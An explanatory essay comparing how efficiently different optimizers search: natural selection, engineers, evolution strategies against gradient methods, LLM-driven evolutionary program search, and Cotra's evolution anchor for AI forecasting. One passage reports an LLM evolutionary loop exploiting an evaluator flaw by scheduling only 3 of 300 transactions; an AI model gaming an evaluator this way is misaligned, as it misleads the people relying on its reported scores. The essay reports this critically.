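In running, engineers have the better parts but animals perform better overall. Burden and colleagues (2024), in *Why animals can outrun robots*, compared the two part by part. Some of their figures are:

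| Measure | Animals | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Stored energy (kWh/kg) | 6.7 | 2.7 (petrol), 0.2 (battery) |
| Power delivered (kW/kg) | 1.2 | 0.2 (petrol), 10.9 (battery) |
| Refuelling power (kW/kg) | 0.8 | 28,500 (petrol), 0.2 (battery) |
| Frame strength for its density (kPa·m³/kg) | under 90 | 516 (carbon fibre) |
| Muscle or motor power (W/kg) | 50–350 | 1,000–10,000 |
| Number of strain sensors | 100–10,000 | about 10 |

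In his own account of the study, *Why can animals outrun robots?* (2024), Burden concludes that the animals' advantage must lie in how their parts work together. Fat would give a robot more range than petrol or batteries, but not if the robot can refuel on the way. Animals also have far more neurons than the chips in the comparison, but they may not need them to run. One parasitic wasp destroys over 7,000 of its roughly 7,400 neurons as it matures, and it can still fly and find hosts with the few hundred that remain.

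The team planned to score whole animals and robots too, but found that existing measures of agility and robustness didn't capture what observers can plainly see. Burden thinks this partly explains the robots' poor performance, because engineers optimize for specifications and nobody has written a good specification for agility. If so, the comparison reflects how well people define the objective as well as how well they search for a solution.

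### The case that evolution is a poor designer

Comparing finished products also ignores how long they took to develop. Yudkowsky's *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (2007) argues that evolution is a far slower designer than people are, using two formulas from population genetics:

generations for a mutation to spread = 2 ln(N)/s

chance that it spreads at all = 2s

A mutation with a 3% fitness advantage in a population of 100,000 has only a 6% chance of spreading to everyone, and takes 768 generations if it does. With a 1% advantage in a population of a million, the spread takes 2,763 generations. If the mutation dies out, it may take a hundred generations to occur again in a population of a million.

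Parts that depend on each other take even longer to evolve. Suppose gene B gives a 5% advantage, but only to animals that also have gene A. While 1% of the population has A, B's average advantage is 0.05%, so its chance of spreading is 0.1%. In practice, A must become common before B can start to spread, and each step may take a thousand generations. A human programmer can design a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon and post the code for others to copy, whereas foxes can't copy venom from snakes.

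However, these formulas give the time for only one gene to spread. Recombination can let many independent genes spread at once, as in MacKay's model, but it doesn't help with genes that must spread in sequence, like A and B.

Commenters on the essay also objected that waiting 768 rounds for a 3% improvement could be worthwhile if each round uses few resources, and that blind variation may be the best option when nobody has the knowledge to do better. Yudkowsky answered that simulated evolution can match people at adjusting a single shape or writing a very short program, but does badly on anything larger. Another commenter argued that it would be fairer to compare one simple mechanism of evolution with an equally simple mechanism in the human brain than with the entire brain.

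Yudkowsky makes a good case that people, once they have their education and tools, are faster at designing interdependent parts. But the formulas don't show how many times faster, because there is no equivalent formula for what a programmer accomplishes in an afternoon.

### Learning curves as random search

Rates of improvement avoid the need to compare different kinds of product. Since a 1936 study of aircraft costs by T. P. Wright (not one of the Wright brothers), researchers have often found that a product's cost falls along a learning curve:

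c(y) ∝ y^(−α)

Here c is the cost of one unit, y is the total number made so far, and α sets the rate of improvement. Each doubling of y multiplies the cost by 2^(−α), which is called the progress ratio. A typical value is 0.8, meaning that the 200th aircraft costs 80% as much as the 100th.

McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, showed that random trial and error can produce such a curve. In their model, a product has many components, and changing one also changes the costs of some others. Each attempt at innovation has four steps:

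1. Pick a component at random.
2. Find the d components that a change to it affects, including itself.
3. Draw a new random cost for each of them.
4. Keep the new costs if their total is lower, and otherwise discard them.

With a single component whose possible costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance that a random draw beats the current cost c is simply c. As the cost falls, improvements become rarer, and after t attempts the average cost is 1/(1 + t). When d components change together, their new costs must be low in total, so the chance of success falls in proportion to c^d. Cheap options may also be rarer than an even spread implies. If the chance that a component's new cost is below c is proportional to c^γ, the chance of improving the whole group is proportional to c^(γd), which gives:

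α = 1/(γd)

For example, if γ is 1 and each change affects three components, α is 1/3 and the progress ratio is 2^(−1/3), or 0.79, close to the typical value. Halving the cost then takes eight times as many attempts, and cutting it tenfold takes a thousand times as many. For a group of three components, each halving adds 3 outcome bits, because a random redesign becomes eight times less likely to do as well.

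The total number of components doesn't affect α in the long run. If some components are more connected than others, α depends on the bottleneck, the component hardest to change without disturbing many others. A product with such a bottleneck tends to improve in occasional large jumps.

The match with real learning curves doesn't show that engineers search at random. McNerney and colleagues say an intelligent designer should do better than random search by using science and past designs. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) objects that such models search a fixed set of possibilities and leave out the exchange between science and technology.

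It is also hard to rank optimizers by their learning curves. In the model, γ reflects both the difficulty of the problem and the skill of the inventors, so an unskilled team working on an easy product could have the same curve as a skilled team working on a hard one. Since nobody records every attempt at innovation, researchers use substitutes such as units produced, research spending or time, and they disagree about which is best.

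### Counting the Wright brothers' trials

For a few projects, we can count physical trials directly. Wilbur and Orville Wright's 1901 glider produced only a third of the lift they had calculated using data from the German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal. According to NASA, they then built a wind tunnel from a wooden box and a fan, made 100 to 200 small steel wings for quick tests, and chose about 30 for detailed study. They used the results to design their 1902 glider, which performed much better and led directly to the aircraft that flew in 1903.

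Even this well-documented case has no single trial count. The National Park Service counts over 200 surfaces tested in about two months. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission says the formal tests used 38 wing shapes at 45 angles each, which comes to about 1,700 combinations. NASA notes that the data for many other models no longer exist.

By any of these counts, the Wrights needed few trials. If each organism's life is one evaluation, a population of 10,000 birds makes more evaluations in one generation than they did. The best of 200 randomly chosen wings would score only about 7.6 bits against other wings of the same general kind, so the brothers' prior knowledge must account for most of what made the design unlikely to arise by chance.

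Theory let the Wright brothers use small models and test fewer of them. Lift is roughly proportional to wing area and to the square of airspeed, so they could use a model the size of a playing card to predict the lift of a wing thousands of times larger. They also changed one variable at a time in their detailed tests. For instance, three of their flat plates had the same area but were one, four and six times as wide as they were deep. With five variables and five settings for each, testing every combination would take 3,125 models, while changing one variable at a time from a common starting shape would take 21. The second method works well only if the variables act mostly independently.

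The tests also helped locate an error. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission says the brothers were surprised to find Lilienthal's tables largely correct, and attributes the error to Smeaton's coefficient, a standard constant in the lift formula. Correcting a constant improves the predictions for every wing. However, the Smithsonian's *The Wright Brothers* says the tests proved Lilienthal's calculations wrong.

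The small number of wind-tunnel trials leaves out Lilienthal's experiments, the brothers' two earlier gliders, and the nearly one thousand flights they made in 1902, which tested the new wings and gave the brothers flying practice.

### Where to measure the output

Measuring the effect of a new engineering tool also requires choosing which product to count. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 software developers who adopted AI coding tools. They compared each developer with a similarly active one from a year earlier who hadn't adopted the tool. The table shows the increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a pull request is a request for colleagues to accept changes into a shared project.

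| Output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | All tools combined, including autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 1,630% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | 30% |

The same tools therefore multiply output by 17 if we count lines of code, but by only 1.3 if we count finished releases. AI may write wordier code, which would inflate the first figure, but Demirer and colleagues attribute most of the difference to bottlenecks. People still have to review code, combine it and decide what to release, and extra code is a poor substitute for that work. In the model they fitted to the autocomplete results, even unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9% if people did no more work at the later stages. Interactive agents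 raise releases by more than this, probably because they also help with some of those stages.

The gain disappears when it is measured by how much people use the software. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but each month's new apps together still received roughly the same number of ratings in their first three months. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps are worse or users have too little time to discover them. Their data also exclude most private business software, and the developers they studied had adopted their tools by December 2025, before the release of today's stronger agents.

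## Setting different optimizers the same problem

Lines of code, commits and releases give different results for the same tool. A contest on a shared problem avoids this because the organizers choose one objective before anyone starts. They also fix the information each optimizer starts with and the unit its budget is measured in, such as evaluations or hours. They then record the best result each optimizer has reached at several budgets, repeat the runs to average out luck, and plot result against budget. An optimizer whose curve is higher at every budget wins on that problem, but if the curves cross, the winner depends on the budget and no single number can rank them.

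### Evolution strategies against gradient methods

Researchers have run many such contests between evolution strategies and methods that use backpropagation. An evolution strategy makes N copies of a network, adds different random noise to the weights of each copy, and scores them all. In the version now used for language models, it then changes the original weights by:

Δθ = (α/N) Σ Zᵢεᵢ

Here εᵢ is the noise added to copy i, α is the step size, and Zᵢ is how many standard deviations the copy's score is above or below the average. The network moves toward noise that scored well and away from noise that scored badly, and the copies are thrown away.

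In *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) trained networks to control simulated robots, using either an evolution strategy or TRPO, a reinforcement learning method that uses gradients. The table shows the number of simulated time steps the evolution strategy needed, divided by the number TRPO needed, to reach each of four stages of TRPO's progress.

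| Robot | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.53 | 3.64 | 6.05 | 6.94 |
| Walker2d | 0.41 | 5.69 | 8.02 | 7.88 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Swimmer | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.30 |

On Hopper and Walker2d, the evolution strategy made the first quarter of the progress in about half as many steps, but needed seven or eight times as many to make all of it. On HalfCheetah and Swimmer, it needed fewer steps at every stage.

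The comparison also depends on whether we measure data, computation or time. On 51 Atari games, Salimans and colleagues gave the evolution strategy a billion frames of play and compared it with published results for A3C, a gradient method that had used 320 million. The two used about the same amount of computation, because the evolution strategy does no backpropagation. The evolution strategy did better on 23 games and worse on 28. It finished in an hour on 720 processors, while A3C had trained for a day.

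### The same contest with language models

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used an evolution strategy to train language models with up to 8 billion parameters, with only 30 copies per round. The models had to solve Countdown puzzles, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 (100 × (6 + 3) + 50 = 950). The main comparison was with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which a model writes several answers to each question and gradients make the better ones more likely. With the same number of training evaluations, the evolution strategy raised the average accuracy of seven models by 36.4 percentage points, and GRPO by 21.4. The smallest model improved from 0.1% to 14.4% with the evolution strategy, but only to 0.5% with GRPO.

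*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) reports a smaller gap for a newer model with 4 billion parameters, trained on four tasks.

| | Before training | GRPO | Evolution strategy, 100 rounds | Evolution strategy, 300 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5% | 74.5% | 75.1% | 78.6% |
| Mathematics | 61.8% | 68.8% | 72.4% | 74.0% |
| Chemistry | 63.4% | 74.9% | 68.1% | 76.5% |
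| Reading comprehension | 83.7% | 86.6% | 87.2% | 88.1% |
| FLOP relative to GRPO | | 1 | 3.7 | 11.2 |

The evolution strategy's wins took much more computation than GRPO used. In each of 100 rounds, 30 copies answered 200 questions each, for a total of 600,000 answers, while GRPO used about 40,000. On chemistry, the evolution strategy was still behind with 3.7 times GRPO's computation and moved ahead only with 11 times as much. Small differences in the table may also be due to chance. When Hoy and colleagues repeated the Countdown training three times, GRPO averaged 69.2% with a standard deviation of 4.9 points.

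Even the FLOP ratio depends on which operations are counted. For each answer, Hoy and colleagues count three passes through a network for GRPO, including the compute-intensive backward pass. *Asynchrony Is Nearly Free for Evolution Strategies on Long-Horizon LLM Agentic Tasks* (2026) also counts generating the answer as a separate step. Counted this way, the ratio falls from 3.7 to 3.0.

In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) instead gave their evolution strategy and GRPO equal hardware and time. On one graphics processor (GPU), the evolution strategy reached 35% on Countdown and GRPO reached 23%. They used a recurrent model, which needs little memory per answer, so the evolution strategy could generate 1,024 answers at once, compared with 64 for GRPO. With Qwen models, which use the more common transformer design, the two methods performed about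 equally.

Sarkar and colleagues also used an evolution strategy to train a small language model from scratch, with up to 1,048,576 copies of the model. Its loss fell to 3.40 bits per byte of text, while a transformer of similar dimensions, trained by backpropagation on the same amount of text per step, reached 3.58. However, the evolution strategy used about 180 times as many GPU-hours. The two networks also had different designs, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the optimizer.

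### Why scores alone can be enough

Pretraining seems to make many useful changes to a model easy to find. If every direction in parameter space mattered, 30 copies would be far too few to improve a model with billions of parameters using only their scores.

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added random noise to pretrained models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Larger models had a larger share of noisy copies that beat the original on a given task. They based a training method on this, which generates thousands of noisy copies, keeps the best 50 and combines their answers by vote. With equal training FLOP, it matched or beat GRPO and evolution strategies in most of their tests. However, every answer requires running 50 models, and part of the gain came from better formatting.

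The researchers reproduced the effect in a small network that predicts curves. Without pretraining, none of 1,000 random guesses at its weights came close to continuing a straight line. After pretraining on a mixture of curves, some guesses continued it well. Measured against the pretrained model, a gain that one noisy copy in 100 achieves is worth only 6.6 outcome bits, because pretraining had already produced most of the improbable improvement.

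An evolution strategy can improve a model without finding a copy that beats the original. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model with 7 billion parameters, trained this way on small Sudoku puzzles, kept improving through long stretches in which all 30 copies were worse than it was. Salimans and colleagues had considered occasional better copies crucial.

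The combined update can improve the original even when the copies score worse, because it is a much smaller step than the noise added to each copy. In billions of dimensions, random noise has almost the same length every time, so moving away from a good position lowers each copy's score by about the same amount. The remaining differences between copies partly reflect whether their noise points uphill. Suppose the original scores 80, and the copies average 60 with a standard deviation of 1 point that comes entirely from the slope. With the settings Dailey and colleagues used, the combined update is about 11 times shorter than the noise in one copy. If the drop in score from moving grows with the square of the distance, it shrinks from 20 points to about 0.17. The update also gains about 0.5 points from the slope, so the original improves by about 0.33.

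Averaging over N copies keeps the expected movement along the slope constant and shrinks the sideways movement by a factor of √N. In the simplest version of the model that Dailey and colleagues analyse, the sideways movement is √((d − 1)/N) times as long as the movement along the slope, where d is the number of parameters. With 7 billion parameters and 30 copies, it is about 15,000 times as long. The method still works because most sideways directions barely affect the task.

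Hoy and colleagues confirmed that the weights drift almost like a random walk. After T rounds, the expected squared distance from the start is α²Td/N. For their model after 100 rounds, this gives a distance of about 87, and they measured 87.3. GRPO moved the weights by only 1.0 and reached similar accuracy.

The drift can still affect abilities that scores on the training tasks don't measure. Hoy and colleagues trained the model on all four tasks in turn with each method. The evolution strategy lowered its score on a general knowledge test from 77.5% to 73.8%, while GRPO raised it to 78.3%. On a test of following instructions, the evolution strategy raised the score by 2.2 points and GRPO lowered it by 1.3.

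These experiments are weak evidence about natural selection. An evolution strategy builds the next network by adding good changes and subtracting bad ones, but animals can't inherit the reverse of a harmful mutation. Dailey and colleagues also tried following only the best of the 30 directions, which is closer to natural selection. The model still improved, but less than with the average of all 30.

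### Laboratory evolution and computational design

Protein engineers often test their methods on the Kemp elimination, a simple reaction in which an enzyme removes a proton from a carbon atom. They use M⁻¹s⁻¹ to measure an enzyme's efficiency, which combines how fast it works with how well it performs at low concentrations.

*Use of an Improved Matching Algorithm to Select Scaffolds for Enzyme Design* describes HG3, a computer-designed enzyme with an efficiency of 430. Other researchers then put it through 17 rounds of directed evolution, each time mutating the enzyme, testing the variants and continuing with the best. Its efficiency rose to 230,000, a 535-fold gain, or about 45% per round. The final enzyme resembled the ideal that the designers had aimed for but their software hadn't found.

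Evolution started from the designed enzyme, so its 535-fold gain does not mean it was 535 times better than design. The *Spiers Memorial Lecture* describes this as the usual order of work, with computers providing modest catalysts that directed evolution then improves. Design raised the activity from nothing useful to 430, which can't be expressed as a ratio because the starting point was zero.

Computation can also make evolution faster. *Enriching productive mutational paths accelerates enzyme evolution* describes a project that used computation to remove destabilizing mutations before each round of testing. The project took five rounds to produce an enzyme about as active as the one that had taken 17 rounds. The two enzymes differ at 29 positions, so the problem has more than one good solution.

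Even a very small search can help if the predictions guiding it are good. *Enzyme Enhancement Through Computational Stability Design Targeting NMR-Determined Catalytic Hotspots* tested only 25 predicted variants of a Kemp enzyme that was already close to the best known. Their activities differed by a factor of about 50, and the best variant was about three times as active as the original. A threefold gain from a good enzyme may be harder to achieve than a larger gain from a poor one, so this result can't be compared directly with HG3's gains.

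Design without evolution has improved too. *Complete computational design of high-efficiency Kemp elimination enzymes* (Listov et al., 2025) reported a design with an efficiency of 12,700, about 30 times that of HG3. Redesigning one more position raised the efficiency above 100,000, within about a factor of two of the enzyme that took 17 rounds to evolve.

A fair comparison would give both methods the same starting enzyme and the same number of laboratory tests. Giving them the same number of rounds isn't enough, because one round may test a few dozen variants and another may test thousands.

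### People against AI agents

RE-Bench, which the AI evaluation organization METR published in 2024, compared human experts with AI agents on seven machine-learning research problems, such as making a program run faster. METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher. With 32 hours, divided among several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the agents.

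The agents tried ideas much faster, while the people gained more from extra time. The ratios also depend on where the scale begins. METR scored the shared starting program as 0 and a strong reference solution as 1, so "four times as high" means four times the improvement over the starting program.

The agents in RE-Bench were 2024 models, so the eight-hour crossing is out of date. *EvoTrainer* (2026) describes an AI system that improves both a language model and the program that trains it. On software engineering tasks, the researchers compared it with people improving the same kinds of models. The people kept more versions, ran more training steps and used more GPU-hours, but the AI system's final models scored higher at both model sizes.

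In this case, the AI system won with the smaller training budget. But GPU-hours don't include the time people spent working, and we can't tell from the final scores whether people were ahead earlier.

### Language models inside an evolutionary loop

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) combines all three optimizers. A language model edits a program, an automatic evaluator scores it, and the best programs go into the next round. Gradient descent trained the language model, selection chooses among its programs, and engineers wrote the evaluator.

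*Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) compares three systems of this kind on five tasks, with 40 runs per system on each task and 200 proposed programs per run. On Cloudcast, a task about sending data cheaply between computers, the systems' ranking depended on the number of runs. The table gives the expected best score in thousandths, where higher is better.

| System | One run | Best of 40 runs |
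|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 1.19 | 1.82 |
| OpenEvolve | 1.33 | 1.52 |
| AdaEvolve | 1.50 | 1.59 |

EvoX is last with one run and first with 40. Many papers test a single run, and such a test would have picked AdaEvolve.

*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers, tested whether evolution was helping at all. They removed selection and had the model write each program from scratch. One proposal in the evolutionary loop used about six times as many tokens as a fresh program, because the prompt included earlier programs. With equal numbers of tokens, evolution's advantage was 5% or less in 12 of 15 combinations of system and task. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, which involves placing points in a triangle, the advantage was 23% to 28%. Editing a good solution kept improving the results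 on that problem, while on the other tasks a fresh attempt was nearly as good.

Part of the original advantage came from exploiting a flaw in the evaluator. On a scheduling task, the best program scored five times as high as independent sampling by scheduling only 3 of 300 transactions, which the evaluator accepted. Once the evaluator required all 300, the advantage fell to 2%. An optimizer that searches harder is also more likely to find such a flaw, so a comparison of optimizers needs an independent check of the winning result.

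The comparison may still understate evolution's advantage at larger budgets. By the end, fresh sampling had nearly stopped improving on most tasks, while evolution was still improving. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) found a similar pattern with programs that manage mobile networks. Across 64 proposals, evolution kept improving, while prompting alone gained little after the first few. But that test measured the budget in proposals, so evolution may have used more tokens.

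Some hybrids are even harder to separate into parts. *GAE* (2026) scores each new program by how much it improves on its parent, then uses those scores to train the language model by gradient descent, so selection changes the model that proposes the next programs. Researchers can measure what one part contributes by removing it and running the rest with the same budget, as Oved and colleagues did with selection. But contributions measured this way may not add up to the total, because each part may work only when the others are present.

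### Costs outside the budget

All these contests begin after much of the work has been done. When two methods train copies of the same pretrained model, pretraining adds the same amount of work to both, so it doesn't affect their ranking. It does matter when either method is compared with a person or natural selection, neither of which started with that model.

Setting up a method also takes work. Qiu and colleagues used the same settings for every evolution strategy run, but searched for good settings separately for each reinforcement learning experiment. Their final comparison leaves out that search. *How Low Can You Go* (2026) tests Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to earlier scores and uses it to choose the next trial. On one mathematics model, Bayesian optimization passed GRPO's final accuracy with its first guided batch of 256 answers, whereas a typical GRPO run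 used 101,000. The 256 answers exclude the initial trials that the statistical model needed before it could guide the search.

A time limit favours methods that can run many trials at once, provided enough processors are available. Salimans and colleagues used evolution strategies to teach a simulated humanoid to walk, which took 11 hours on 18 processor cores and 10 minutes on 1,440. *Cooperative Coevolution for Resource-Constrained Agentic LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that evolution strategies often need many GPU-hours, which means long waits when few processors are available.

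Organizers can also decide the winner by their choice of problem, since a contest on the Heilbronn problem alone would strongly favour evolutionary search.

In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. That is about 880,000 agent-hours, or 100 years of continuous work by one agent. But a budget in agent-hours doesn't show how much computation the agents used, or whether 1,000 agents could have found the proof in 880 hours.

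A full account would add the cost of training the model, the human work of choosing the problem and organizing the agents, any failed attempts, and the mathematics that the agents started with. Part of that mathematics is in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge, while OpenAI denies having seen that work. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that needs no outside force, but it proves a different theorem, so it can't serve as a rival result on the same chart.

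The OpenAI proof has no score in outcome bits until someone chooses a baseline. One possible baseline is the rest of the mathematical community over the same 88 hours, but nobody has the data to estimate its chance of success. Against a baseline of random typing, a particular text of a million characters, drawn from 100 symbols, would score 6.6 million bits. The true score would be lower because many other texts would also be valid proofs, but nobody knows how many.

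## Converting everything into computation

The computation used by any computer program can be measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), but OpenAI has not said how many its 10,000 agents performed for the Navier–Stokes proof. Forecasters have also tried to express natural selection and engineering in FLOP.

Gradient descent's operations can be counted directly. Running a typical language model on one token takes about two operations per parameter, and the backward pass takes another four. A model with 500 billion parameters that trains on 33 trillion tokens therefore uses 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3.3 × 10¹³), or about 10²⁶ FLOP. Animals don't do floating-point arithmetic, so for natural selection, forecasters estimate how much computation a computer would need to imitate the animals. For engineering, they usually ignore the effort engineers put in and measure how much computation an invention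 saves.

### The evolution anchor

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, forecast when it would become affordable to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with at least as large an effect as the Industrial Revolution. As Epoch AI explains, Cotra treated the human brain as proof that some amount of computation can produce a general intelligence, and asked how much computation had "trained" it. Cotra used six estimates, called biological anchors, because the question has no single answer. One is the computation one brain performs before adulthood. The largest, the evolution anchor, is all the computation animal brains have performed since the first neurons.

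Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes the calculation. Neurons appeared roughly 600 million years ago, or about 10¹⁶ seconds. Cotra assumed that our average ancestor over that time was about as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs perhaps 10⁴ FLOP per second, and that about 10²¹ such animals were alive at any moment. The total is:

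10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP per second × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP

Including larger brains would not change this estimate much. Cotra estimates that each person's brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so the seven billion people in the calculation perform about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP per second, slightly less than the nematodes' 10²⁵. The human total was much smaller for most of history because there were far fewer people.

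Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, made a similar estimate from insects. They multiplied 10¹⁹ insects by 10⁵ neurons each, about as many as a fruit fly has, then multiplied by ten to account for other animals, which gives 10²⁵ neurons. The computation required to simulate them depends on how much detail each neuron needs.

| Model of a neuron | FLOP per second per neuron | Total for a billion years |
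|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons simulated together | 1–10 | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁴² |
| Very simple neuron | 1,000 | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
| Electrically realistic neuron | 1.2 million | 4 × 10⁴⁷ |
| Neuron divided into many compartments | 10⁹–10¹⁰ | about 4 × 10⁵⁰ to 4 × 10⁵¹ |

Shulman and Bostrom estimate that a computer would need a speed of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second to do all this in one year. The upper end matches the table. The lower end should apparently be 10³⁴, since that is the speed needed to simulate 10²⁵ neurons, at 1 FLOP per second each, through a billion years in one year.

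Both estimates count neurons because testing candidates usually takes more computation than any other part of an evolutionary algorithm, and testing for intelligence plausibly means simulating a brain as it develops, learns and acts. Both leave out the 4 to 6 × 10³⁰ bacteria and other simple cells alive today. Shulman and Bostrom justify this by noting that engineers can power computers with electricity, so they don't need to rediscover how cells get energy.

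### Bodies, worlds and wasted effort

Neurons respond to what an animal senses, so a simulation also needs a world for the animal to sense. Sempere compares this to the Go-playing program AlphaGo, whose developers had to simulate the board as well as the player.

Simulating an environment could add a negligible amount of computation or far more than the anchor's 10⁴¹ FLOP. Sempere estimates that the video game Minecraft needs about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per second, so running one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds would add only 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. But if every nematode needed its own world of that complexity, the total would rise to 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, collected other proposals, including 10⁶⁰ FLOP for simulating the whole Earth down to its molecules. They tried to improve on these figures and gave up after about 20 hours, partly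 because nobody knows how simple a world could be and still produce intelligence.

Ahuja and Schmidt had more success with energy. The forecaster Ege Erdil had converted the sunlight that reaches Earth into computation at the theoretical limit of efficiency, and got 10⁴⁵ FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt instead used the efficiency of a human brain, which gave 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, or of a human body, which gave 2 × 10⁴⁰. They present these totals as upper bounds, but sunlight delivers about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts. If 20-watt brains performing 10¹⁵ FLOP per second used all of it for 10¹⁶ seconds, they would perform about 10⁴⁷ FLOP. The totals aren't firm upper bounds, because they correspond to only about a millionth of the sunlight.

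Other considerations lower the anchor. Natural selection did not specifically favor intelligence, and the extra food and slower growth that a bigger brain requires often outweigh its benefits to the animal. Selection also acted on contests between immune systems and parasites, and evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. Shulman and Bostrom think engineers running simulated evolution could avoid this waste, for example by setting a smooth series of increasingly hard intelligence tests. They say this could reduce the computation required by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Cotra's figure would then fall to 10³⁶, 10³¹ or 10¹⁶ FLOP, the last of which a home computer could perform in a few hours.

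### Observer selection

The anchor also assumes that simulating one Earth would be enough to produce intelligence. Suppose intelligence evolves on only one in a million planets with life. Copying evolution would then require simulating about a million planets to expect one success, which raises the estimate from 10⁴¹ to 10⁴⁷. Our existence doesn't easily rule this out, because anyone who asks the question lives on a planet where intelligence evolved.

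Philosophers disagree about how to reason from our own existence, and Shulman and Bostrom consider the two leading approaches. Under the self-sampling assumption, we should reason as if we were a random member of some class of observers. If the class is all intelligent beings, every member comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, whether such planets are common or rare, so our existence is not evidence for either possibility.

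The self-indication assumption adds that, other things equal, we should favour theories on which more observers exist. Someone who began undecided between intelligence evolving on every planet with life and on one in a million would then consider the first a million times more likely. The rule can overwhelm almost any evidence. Even if other evidence favoured the theory that intelligence evolves on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ by a trillion trillion to one, someone who accepts the assumption should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence isn't that hard to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from almost no observation. The rule doesn't simply favour the theory on which intelligence evolves most easily, though. If intelligence evolved quickly everywhere, few observers would find themselves on a planet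 where it took 4.5 billion years.

Under self-sampling, the useful evidence is anything that evolved outside our own line of descent, since selection effects don't guarantee that we would see it. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses evolved memory and tool use separately. Crows, whose line split from ours about 300 million years ago, also make tools. So evolving a clever animal from one with a simple nervous system probably didn't take extraordinary luck. But all these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, and no other living species has reached human-level intelligence, so extraordinary luck could still have been needed to evolve neurons or to get from clever animals to human-level intelligence. In their list, Ahuja and Schmidt put the possible effect on the anchor at up to six orders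 of magnitude.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Cotra gave the evolution anchor a 10% weight in the forecast. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the combined result was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021), Yudkowsky rejected the whole method. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI would arrive once computers could draw that much power. Yudkowsky thought that counting the operations performed by a brain or by evolution was no better a basis for prediction, because engineers would reach intelligence by a method that uses computation differently. A new approach could also suddenly make the calculation irrelevant.

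Defenders replied that the anchor was meant only to bound the date. Gradient descent needs less computation than evolutionary search, so the amount evolution used is a soft upper limit on what engineers would need. Yudkowsky answered that an estimate known in advance to be too high shouldn't move the forecast's central date later.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges the dispute with hindsight. The new approach that Yudkowsky expected had not appeared by 2026, and progress had been about as smooth and measurable as Cotra assumed. But Yudkowsky was right that 2052 was too late. Cotra's main error was to underestimate the growth of "effective" computation, the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. Her assumptions implied that it would grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, while later data from Epoch AI gave a factor of 10.7.

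The forecast date depends more on the growth rate than on the anchor. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, which is 18 orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor. If effective computation grew by a factor of 3.6 a year, it would take 32 years to close that gap, and at a factor of 10.7 it would take under 18. An error of four orders of magnitude in the anchor moves the date by only seven years at the slower rate and four at the faster one. Astral Codex Ten notes that removing every anchor except the most plausible one, a human brain that must plan hours or days ahead, barely changes the forecast.

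### Fifteen orders of magnitude

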